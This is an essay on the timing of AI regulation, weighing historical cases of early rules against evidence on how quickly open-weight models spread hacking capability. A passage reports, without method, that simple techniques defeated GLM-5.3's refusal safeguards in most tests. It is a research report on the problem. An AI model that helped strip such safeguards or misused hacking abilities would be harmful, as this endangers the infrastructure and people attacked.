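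Angry voters may also choose rules that have little to do with catastrophic risk. In the midterms they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Edgewater, Florida, voted to write a ban on data centres into its charter. Such a ban may spare residents noise and higher electricity bills, but it does not make any model safer, because developers can build elsewhere. It may also be harder to undo than an ordinary law, since changing a city charter usually takes another public vote. Advocates of waiting fear poorly aimed, lasting rules like this one, which came after the federal government had gone years without passing a law on frontier AI.

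In 2024, Ball warned AI safety advocates against an "unholy alliance" with unions and others who simply disliked the technology, because AI safety could then become the "anti-AI" movement its opponents accused it of being. Those advocates had just lost a fight over a fairly narrow bill. But as Astral Codex Ten replied, defeating narrow bills makes broad alliances more attractive, since supporters who have already compromised and lost have less reason to compromise again.

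The two-period model assumes that waiting causes no loss if AI proves benign, but angry voters could impose a bad rule on a benign technology. If there is an even chance that they will, and the rule causes a loss of 50, the expected loss from waiting rises from 44 to 66.5, more than the 60 from acting early. Anger could also make a government more likely to act on a real danger. If it raises that probability, q, from 0.7 to 0.85, the expected loss from waiting falls to 54.5. These figures assume that an early rule would have calmed the public, which is doubtful because SB 53 was already in force when California proposed its emergency shutdowns.

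## Past technologies said to have been regulated too early

No AI law has been in force for long, so advocates of waiting often look to how early rules affected older technologies. Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then pass laws against it. He traces it from the printing press, which the Catholic Church at first called a "divine art", through comic books and radio to video games. Dickinson and Frazier add the elevator, which frightened people even after many successful demonstrations and soon led to many regulations and court cases. But builders still installed elevators in tall buildings all over the world, so the example doesn't show that regulation did any damage.

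Critics of early regulation have stronger examples in Britain's Locomotive Acts, American nuclear licensing, the American ban on supersonic flight over land, and European law on genetically modified organisms. In the two-period model, these cases are mainly relevant to K, the further cost of a rule that proves unnecessary and nobody can remove.

### Britain's Locomotive Acts

The Locomotive Acts came later than their reputation suggests. John Agnew, who has studied Victorian arguments over steam engines on roads, notes that Walter Hancock's steam carriage carried 2,980 passengers around London in about a month in 1836. Parliament passed the first Locomotive Act only in 1861, after farmers and hauliers had begun using heavy traction engines that alarmed horses.

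The 1861 Act limited engines to 10 miles an hour, or 5 in towns, and required a crew of two, according to Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses*. It also let local opponents ask the government to ban engines from their roads during the day. The Home Secretary said he had to grant a ban if the chief constable confirmed the applicants' account. Under a ban, a farmer could not drive a steam plough along the road from one field to the next in daylight.

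After a campaign by engine users, Parliament passed a new Act in 1865. It cut the speed limits to 4 and 2 miles an hour and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn riders and signal the engine to stop if a horse took fright. The flag dealt with a real danger on roads full of horses, though it looks absurd now. Regulation also helped the industry at first. Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, reports that road steamers multiplied faster once the Locomotive Act gave them legal recognition and ended discriminatory tolls.

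Carl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, and light cars from France and Germany reached Britain in the early 1890s. British law, written for heavy engines, treated them as locomotives and held them to walking pace. In 1896 Parliament freed vehicles under three tons from these restrictions, as the reference article *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* explains, but kept restrictions on the heavy engines.

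There is no reliable figure for what the Locomotive Acts cost the British car industry, and historians disagree about whether they mattered much. Some think the Acts stifled the industry until 1896, while others note that Britain had cheap coal and excellent steam engines, so its engineers had less reason to develop petrol ones. In either case, "premature" is the wrong word, because to avoid hindering the car, Parliament would have had to leave traction engines unregulated for 35 years, and the car did not exist for most of that time.

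### American nuclear licensing

The United States has licensed civilian reactors since the 1950s. Under the original process, a utility needed one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it, so it could spend heavily on construction before knowing whether it would be allowed to operate the plant. Critics blame this process, and the safety requirements that developed alongside it, for the sharp rise in construction costs in the 1970s and 1980s and for the collapse in orders for new reactors.

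Early nuclear regulation was not especially strict. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. In the 1960s, utilities ordered reactors several times larger than any then running, and regulators learned about these designs while crews were building them. Regulators added requirements after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and again after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Builders sometimes had to redesign or tear out finished work.

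How much of the rise in nuclear construction costs came from regulation is still disputed. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is designed to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of this increase. Regulation may also have contributed to the soft costs, because extra inspections and repeated redesign require more supervision.

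Other countries also regulated reactors, but their costs followed different trends. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared seven countries in 2016 and found that costs rose much less in several of them and fell in South Korea. This suggests that how a country regulates and builds reactors matters more than whether it regulates them early.

The collapse in orders for nuclear plants also began before Three Mile Island. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), report that by September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had expected. High interest rates then made delays caused by new safety requirements more expensive, because utilities were paying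 interest on plants that were not yet producing electricity.

In 1992 Congress confirmed a simpler process that lets a utility build and operate a nuclear plant under a single license. The first reactors finished under it, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were still seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, so licensing reform alone evidently did not make American reactors cheap.

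Building fewer nuclear reactors may have led to a great many deaths. Pushker Kharecha and the climate scientist James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, mostly by replacing coal. If regulation did stop many plants from being built, it also led to deaths from coal smoke that regulators did not count.

Still, nuclear power is hardly an example of regulating too early, because dozens of large plants were already under construction when regulators worked out what they wanted. Builders might have spent less if the requirements had come first. The case is also a problem for the argument that AI rules should be easy to revise. Corrections are free in the two-period model, but in the nuclear industry each one could mean rebuilding part of a plant.

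### The American ban on supersonic flight

Since 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA already knew a good deal about the danger when it imposed the ban. In 1964 the government had subjected Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 sonic booms in about six months, and by the end roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Aerospace America attributes the ban to public complaints about annoyance and damage from military test flights.

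The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal to replace the ban on supersonic flight over land, explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and that the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor. The agency therefore banned supersonic speeds instead of setting a noise limit. It said at the time that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it created special permits partly so that someone could demonstrate this.

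Pilots can now fly faster than sound without the sonic boom reaching the ground, using a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the shock wave upwards. If the aircraft is high enough and only slightly faster than sound, the shock wave turns back up before it reaches the ground. NASA studied the effect in test flights in 2012, and the company Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in February 2025.

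The FAA took a long time to reconsider its supersonic ban. It sought information on supersonic aircraft in 1986 and proposed noise limits for their take-offs and landings in 1990, but withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told the agency to lead the development of supersonic standards. It simplified its test permits in 2021 and otherwise worked through the UN's aviation body, which does not expect to finish a standard for quieter booms until 2031.

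On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), and took comments until 17 August, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). Trump's order sets a deadline of June 2027 for final noise standards. The FAA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the ban still applies. Passenger services would also need noise limits for take-off and landing, which the agency has not yet set.

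The proposal would let an aircraft exceed the speed of sound if the pressure wave at ground level stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew from 1976 to 2003, produced about 2 pounds per square foot. The rule would therefore still bar Concorde from supersonic flight over land. The FAA writes that the concerns behind the 1973 ban "remain true today".

The only official cost figure is the FAA's estimate that replacing the ban on supersonic flight over land would save companies and the agency only about $2.4 million in permit paperwork. This excludes the value of the flights the ban prevented, which is hard to estimate. Airlines could fly Concorde at full speed over the ocean, yet only 14 entered commercial service, because it burned a lot of fuel and tickets were very expensive. But more airlines might have bought it, or paid for a better successor,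 if they could have flown it at full speed between New York and Los Angeles.

The FAA's 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land was reasonable at the time, but the agency was wrong to keep it for so long instead of replacing the speed limit with a noise limit. The ban also made its own revision less likely. Few investors would pay to develop a quiet supersonic airliner that could not legally fly at supersonic speed across the United States, and the FAA had little reason to write a noise standard for aircraft that nobody was building.

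### European law on genetically modified organisms

European law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) is the best example of a truly early rule. In 1990 the European Community required a risk assessment and official consent before anyone could release a GMO into the environment. Scientists had run field trials, but no company had yet sold a genetically modified crop in Europe. Nobody had evidence that GMOs harmed people or the environment, or much experience to show that they were safe.

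Legislators replaced the directive in 2001 with a stricter one, which required monitoring after sale and limited each consent to ten years. The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. European farmers still grow only one kind commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. They also feed their livestock large quantities of imported genetically modified soya.

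In a 2014 analysis of 147 studies, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that genetically modified crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers would probably have gained less. In 2010, a European Commission review of more than 130 research projects concluded that the technology was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding.

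In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 directive also covered organisms made by gene editing, which can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. The directive exempts older methods of causing mutations, such as radiation, because people have used them safely for a long time. The ruling therefore extended the anomaly that Wang and colleagues criticise, because a single deliberate change now needs the full approval that random changes are exempt from.

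The Commission proposed a reform in 2023, and negotiators from the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, which still needed formal approval from both institutions. The agreement would exempt gene-edited plants from most of the GMO rules if conventional breeding could also have produced them. Plants with genes from unrelated species would remain under the old law.

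"Premature" describes the European Community's 1990 directive on genetically modified organisms fairly well, because legislators defined the risk by a laboratory technique before they knew whether the technique was dangerous. But acting early does not explain why the restrictions lasted. Legislators reopened the law after eleven years and tightened it because many voters and national governments disliked genetically modified crops. If they had waited until 2001 to legislate, they might have written the same law.

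### Rules that outlived their first target

In three of the four cases, lawmakers exempted, or proposed to exempt, a newer version of the technology while keeping restrictions on the original.

| Rule | What lawmakers had in mind | What the rule later hindered | How long the newer version waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive Acts | Heavy steam engines | Light motor cars | 10 years from Benz's patent |
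| Supersonic ban | Aircraft with loud booms | Flights whose boom never reaches the ground | At least 14 years from NASA's tests, and still waiting |
| EU law on GMOs | Organisms with inserted genes | Plants with small edits | 13 years from the discovery of CRISPR gene editing to the provisional agreement |

Waiting a few more years before passing the first rule would not have prevented this. The FAA would have had to wait about four decades for good evidence on Mach cutoff, with loud supersonic aircraft flying overhead in the meantime. The practical problem was that nobody was required to check whether the rule still suited the technology. AI changes much faster than aircraft, so a ten-year delay in recognising a new kind of model could do far more damage.

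### Recombinant DNA

In the 1970s biologists more successfully handled another new technology, recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists worldwide to pause certain experiments with it. They worried, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape a laboratory and infect people. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger.

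In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to a sealed laboratory. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

In 1977 infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them in a high-security laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA research at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few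 years, until most experiments needed only basic precautions.

The rules did slow some research. In 1978, Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to fly to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene, because American rules required the highest level of containment for it. Their competitors at Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover, and succeeded first. But the delay was short, and American patients could buy insulin made by bacteria by the early 1980s.

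NIH could revise the guidelines on its own after taking expert advice and public comments. Members of Congress introduced several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and if one had passed, relaxing it might have required another Act. The guidelines also allowed many of the worrying experiments under strict containment, so researchers could learn about the danger without exposing the public to it. The people who wanted looser rules were experts who could test the danger themselves.

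A less flattering account is that scientists wrote the rules for their own work and then persuaded their own funder to drop them. They were right about the danger, but the same arrangement might have loosened the rules even if they had been wrong. The case also shows only that NIH could relax a rule, because NIH did not have to strengthen one against the wishes of a rich industry.

Asilomar does not easily support the argument for waiting on AI, because the scientists paused the research while they decided on the rules, and advocates of waiting usually want AI development to continue while governments learn. In the two-period model, the pause lowered λ, the chance that a danger spreads before anyone learns of it, and the flexible guidelines kept r high.

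### The early internet

The United States took a different approach to the internet. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The Clinton administration said in 1997 that the private sector should lead the development of online commerce and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Dickinson quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, then a federal trade commissioner, who credited the internet's benefits to "entrepreneurs' freedom to experiment".

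There is a good case that light regulation helped American internet companies. A website that could be sued over every comment might never have allowed comments, and many of the world's largest internet companies are American. But the US also had more venture capital than Europe, a single large market and decades of government-funded research, and an EU directive gave websites in Europe fairly similar legal protection in 2000. Comparing the two therefore cannot show how much of the American companies' success, if any, came from light regulation.

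Others regard the same policy as a failure. American companies built large businesses on collecting personal data, and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law. State legislators who think they acted too late on social media have reached the opposite conclusion to Ohlhausen's. Both sides can be right, because the policy may have produced useful services at first and left governments too weak to deal with their harms later.

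Section 230 also complicates the idea that the government simply waited, because Congress decided early to exempt platforms from most liability for harmful posts. Exemptions, like restrictions, can be hard to reverse. This one has lasted for 30 years with only one major exception, a 2018 law on sex trafficking, and technology companies defend it fiercely.

The internet is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because its harms grew with the number of users, as in Gans's model, and society could survive responding to them slowly.

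### How people choose their examples

People remember the Locomotive Acts because they seem ridiculous, but a few memorable failures don't show whether early rules usually fail. If governments adopted 100 early rules, a critic could fill an essay with the worst four whether ten or 40 of them had gone badly wrong. Even *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, which is more careful than most such work, calls its cases "representative of how legal rules become misspecified", which is not a claim about how often this happens.

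Dickinson's list of past panics has a similar weakness. Novels, comic books, radio and video games were unlikely to kill many people, so fears about them were bound to look excessive later. A list that included asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide would suggest that people often fear new products too little.

The successes of early rules are also hard to see. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* presents this as a flawed rule, because the Soviet Union developed missiles that came down before completing an orbit and so stayed within the treaty. The two governments agreed on a better definition in 1979. But the treaty may also have stopped both countries from keeping warheads permanently in orbit, though they might have decided against it anyway.

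Historians can sometimes see what a rule prevented by looking at a country without it. In 1960 an American drug regulator, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its manufacturer supplied better evidence of safety. Thousands of children in West Germany, Britain and elsewhere were born with severe limb defects after their mothers took the drug, but the United States had only a small number of cases. If every country had refused it, there would be no such comparison, and Kelsey's caution might now be cited as a needless delay.

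### The search for false alarms

*Late lessons from early warnings*, a pair of European Environment Agency reports from 2001 and 2013, covers the opposite problem of hazards that governments were slow to control. The agency dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, but Britain did not ban all remaining uses until 1999.

The 2013 report has a chapter on leaded petrol by Herbert Needleman and David Gee. Several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning in the early 1920s. In 1925 the head of the US Public Health Service postponed a decision so that experts could investigate. After a few months' work, they found no good grounds for a ban but called for further research. While officials waited for better evidence over the next four decades, the lead industry, which had the most to lose from a ban, paid for most of the research. The US did not begin to phase out leaded petrol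 until the 1970s.

These cases were also included in the reports because they went wrong, so they cannot show that governments usually act too late. While preparing the 2001 report, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. For the 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves and collected 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from books and articles by critics of regulation.

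To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government had to have taken measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence", or a probability of 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. The 88 cases divide as follows:

| Category | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
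| No government regulated it | 11 | The alleged link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a US mass vaccination programme against swine flu, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

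In the 1976 swine flu case, officials considered a proposal to wait and rejected it. That January, a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. One government adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long. They remembered that in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses when an epidemic arrived. The government vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and by December there were reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The evidence suggested that the vaccine had raised the risk of the disease. Storing the vaccine would have let officials decide with more evidence, but only if they could then have distributed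 it in time, which they had good reason to doubt.

Hansen and Tickner started from accusations of unnecessary regulation, not from a list of all precautionary rules, so their four false alarms in 88 cases don't show what share of such rules prove unnecessary. They also classed more than a third of the cases, including GMOs, as unsettled. Among the cases they classed as either real risks or false alarms, four of 32, or one in eight, were false alarms. If half of the unsettled cases also turned out to be false alarms and the other half real risks, the share would be 20 of 64, or nearly a third.

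In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) made a more basic objection to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He said the researchers called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Even a nonexistent risk could count as real under such criteria, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they stand by their main finding.

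The definition of a false alarm is an even bigger problem for the argument about AI than the criteria are. Hansen and Tickner ask whether the risk existed, while Dickinson and Frazier object to rules that are clumsy, outdated or too strict. Sonic booms are real and traction engines did frighten horses, so neither the supersonic ban nor the Locomotive Acts would count as a false alarm. A government could therefore have no false alarms by the agency's standard and still keep a bad rule for 53 years.

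Hansen and Tickner also suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly, though their examples are mixed. Officials abandoned the swine flu programme within a year. But the US required a cancer warning on saccharin from 1977 until 2000, dropping it after scientists had established that the sweetener caused tumours in rats by a process that does not seem to matter in humans. The warning was cheap, though, and it encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners.

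### Why some rules changed and others did not

NIH and the FAA could both revise their rules without a vote in Congress, yet NIH began to relax its guidelines after two and a half years, while the FAA kept its ban for more than five decades. The authority to change a rule is therefore less important than the earlier evidence on executive orders and statutes might suggest, because an agency also needs a reason to use that authority.

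Thousands of researchers wanted to do experiments that the NIH guidelines made difficult, and they kept asking for changes. The FAA faced no similar pressure from airlines, because none was operating a quiet supersonic aircraft. A restriction may last longest when it stops an industry from forming, because nobody can then demonstrate the mistake. An AI law that effectively banned a new way of training models could have this effect, whereas a law that required extra precautions would still let developers show that the precautions were unnecessary.

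Researchers also need to be able to test the danger while the rule is in force. NIH's guidelines allowed risky work in secure laboratories, and the results applied to everyone who used the same strain of bacteria. The FAA's permits allowed test flights only in isolated areas, so the tests could not show how city residents would react to frequent quiet flights.

Evidence of safety may still not be enough to get rules relaxed if the public objects to more than the measured risk. European legislators kept their restrictions on genetically modified crops despite years of reassuring research, partly because many voters also disliked the companies that sold the seeds and the kind of farming they represented. Many people have similar objections to AI companies, so proof that a model was safe might not persuade legislators to relax the rules on it.

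AI is also harder to test than the bacteria were. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* was much the same in 1978 as in 1975, so reassuring results stayed valid. AI developers release new models every few months, and a model that cannot help someone make a weapon may be followed by one that can. Regulators would have to repeat the tests for each generation, and might need to tighten a rule soon after loosening it. Developers would then face some of the uncertainty that made nuclear plants expensive, although they can change a model's safeguards far more cheaply than a utility can rebuild a reactor.

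## Why released AI capabilities are hard to take back

A regulator can tighten a rule after bad test results, but this does little good if thousands of people have already copied the dangerous AI model. In the two-period model, λ is the chance that such copying happens before anyone learns of the danger. With the other starting values unchanged, acting early is better only if λ is above 0.69. The actual value of λ depends on how developers release their AI models and how quickly others catch up.

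### What a developer can still withdraw

Most leading developers keep their models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. These hosted models are the easiest to take back, because the developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer or switch the model off. The developer can also restrict some of a model's abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company planned to release the model widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

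Even a hosted model can become hard to withdraw once people depend on it. If a hospital has rebuilt its appointments and record-keeping around one, switching it off overnight could harm patients. A government would then face the problem Collingridge described with cars, although the provider can still switch the model off and customers can prepare if they have enough notice.

A developer that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) permanently loses the ability to monitor users, cut them off or improve the safeguards on existing copies, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anyone can remove the safeguards and run the model on a private machine. AISI also counts this permanence among the benefits of open weights, because a business can build on a model that its supplier cannot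 change or discontinue.

People can also make a published model more capable. In August 2026, two months after publishing GLM-5.2, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking. According to Z.ai, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), both use the same base model and "every gain comes from post-training", meaning further training of that base. Another group with enough skill and computing power could try something similar with any published model, so testing a model at release cannot establish how dangerous it will eventually be.

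Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous further training could make them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The further-trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "high" level of biological risk. Such testing is a sensible precaution, but it can only cover the training methods the developer knows about at the time.

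Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. Howard points out that a model is "just a bunch of numbers", which a thief can copy and pass on for nothing. A thief might keep the model secret to preserve an advantage. Fewer people could then misuse it, but the public might never learn of the theft. Howard concludes from the ease of copying that restricting release is futile. But the ease of copying is also a reason to require good security, since a company can make theft harder but can do nothing about copies it has given away.

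A published method spreads more slowly because others have to rebuild the capability themselves, but they may need very little information to start. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing its full method. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that DeepSeek released the first really capable open reasoning model four months later, whereas open developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek published a description of its training method along with the weights, so later developers had even less to work out. Even if a government ordered a company to delete a model, other researchers would still know that the approach works.

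### How long a capability stays private

Developers of closed models usually reach a new capability first. Governments and defenders can prepare in the time before an open-weight model matches it. AISI and Epoch AI have measured this lag repeatedly.

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and also had them attack simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On one network, which required 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models compare with each other than of how they would do against a well-protected company. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of a closed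 model released four months earlier.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Barry applied this approach to hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the organisation's other estimates.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
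| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |

Hugging Face, which has an interest in the success of open models, put their general lag at two to five months in a late 2026 report, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. The figures do not show a clear trend, partly because the tests differ, but they all fall between two and ten months, a short time for a legislature to act.

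The lag measures how old a closed model is when an open one matches it, and cannot show how long today's best closed model will keep its lead. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60, and nobody could yet say when an open one would reach that score. AISI also cautions against using the lag to predict when open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose jump in hacking ability was among the largest it had seen.

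Benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. He expected Chinese developers to run into funding problems, which would show up in their models three to nine months later. AISI's testing may instead understate what open models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

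Few people can run the largest open models at home. Moonshot, another Chinese company, says its Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. A criminal group could rent the hardware, but the rental company might notice what it was doing. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A capability may therefore reach well-funded groups within months and individuals some time later.

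### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and called it the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from beginning to end on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

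On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for a safety review. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai had also trained the model to refuse malicious requests. By late September the weights were public, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's testing body had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

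The defenders' head start therefore lasted between four and six months if GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos, which is doubtful. By Barry's measure, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones. The full abilities of Mythos may have taken longer to spread, but a weaker, still useful version of them arrived within half a year.

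The EU took seven months to postpone its high-risk duties. If a legislature had started work on a law the day Anthropic announced Mythos and taken just as long, it would have finished in early November, when GLM-5.3 was already public.

This episode is evidence against a high λ, since people learned of the danger months before it spread. It is also evidence against a high q, the chance that a government acts successfully after waiting. If the short lag reduces q from 0.7 to 0.4, the expected loss from waiting rises from 44 to 68, compared with 60 for acting early. But a government that acts early may also have only a few months to correct its rule. If that correction is just as likely to fail, the expected loss from acting early rises to about 74, and waiting is still slightly better. Acting early is then better only if q falls below about 0.3.

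The warning came because the company that first reached the capability also tested for it and published the results. λ would be higher for a danger that developers did not think to test for, or one that first appeared in a model with public weights.

In 2024, Ball thought such a loss of control was unlikely. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, he argued that companies like Meta and Mistral would publish a model with catastrophic capabilities only if they were "jihadis about releasing open-source models". He expected closed developers to spot misuse and cut it off, and did not believe governments would remain indifferent. But he accepted that a model might jump from harmless to very dangerous.

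Events since then have partly supported Ball. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training before publishing the weights. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In the same month China proposed export controls on AI that generates malicious software, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). But Z.ai, an ordinary commercial company, published GLM-5.3 knowing the model was good at hacking. Ball could reply that GLM-5.3 has not caused a catastrophe. Whether he was right depends on how dangerous these models are.

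### The evidence on hacking

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products and stood to gain from the warning. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that intelligence agencies had given a similar warning in June.

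Some early tests of open models were less alarming. In July, British and American testers used a benchmark to measure whether Kimi K3 could turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and was much stronger, so reassuring results can go out of date quickly.

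Lambert argued in the early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends. GLM-5.3's weights had by then been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He contrasted this with Wiblin's warning in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

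Soon afterwards, so many critical software flaws were disclosed that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it. He said that "fine" undersold the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period, and that the people who respond to attacks were under strain. More disclosures do not necessarily mean more damage, since defenders find some of the flaws first. Lambert also distinguishes between technology companies having to work very hard and public infrastructure failing, and by the end of October he had seen much more of the first.

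So far, AI hacking has been expensive and disruptive but has not come close to catastrophic risk as defined at the start. However, the most capable closed models are still well ahead of any model the public can download, and the evidence from GLM-5.3 covers only a few months.

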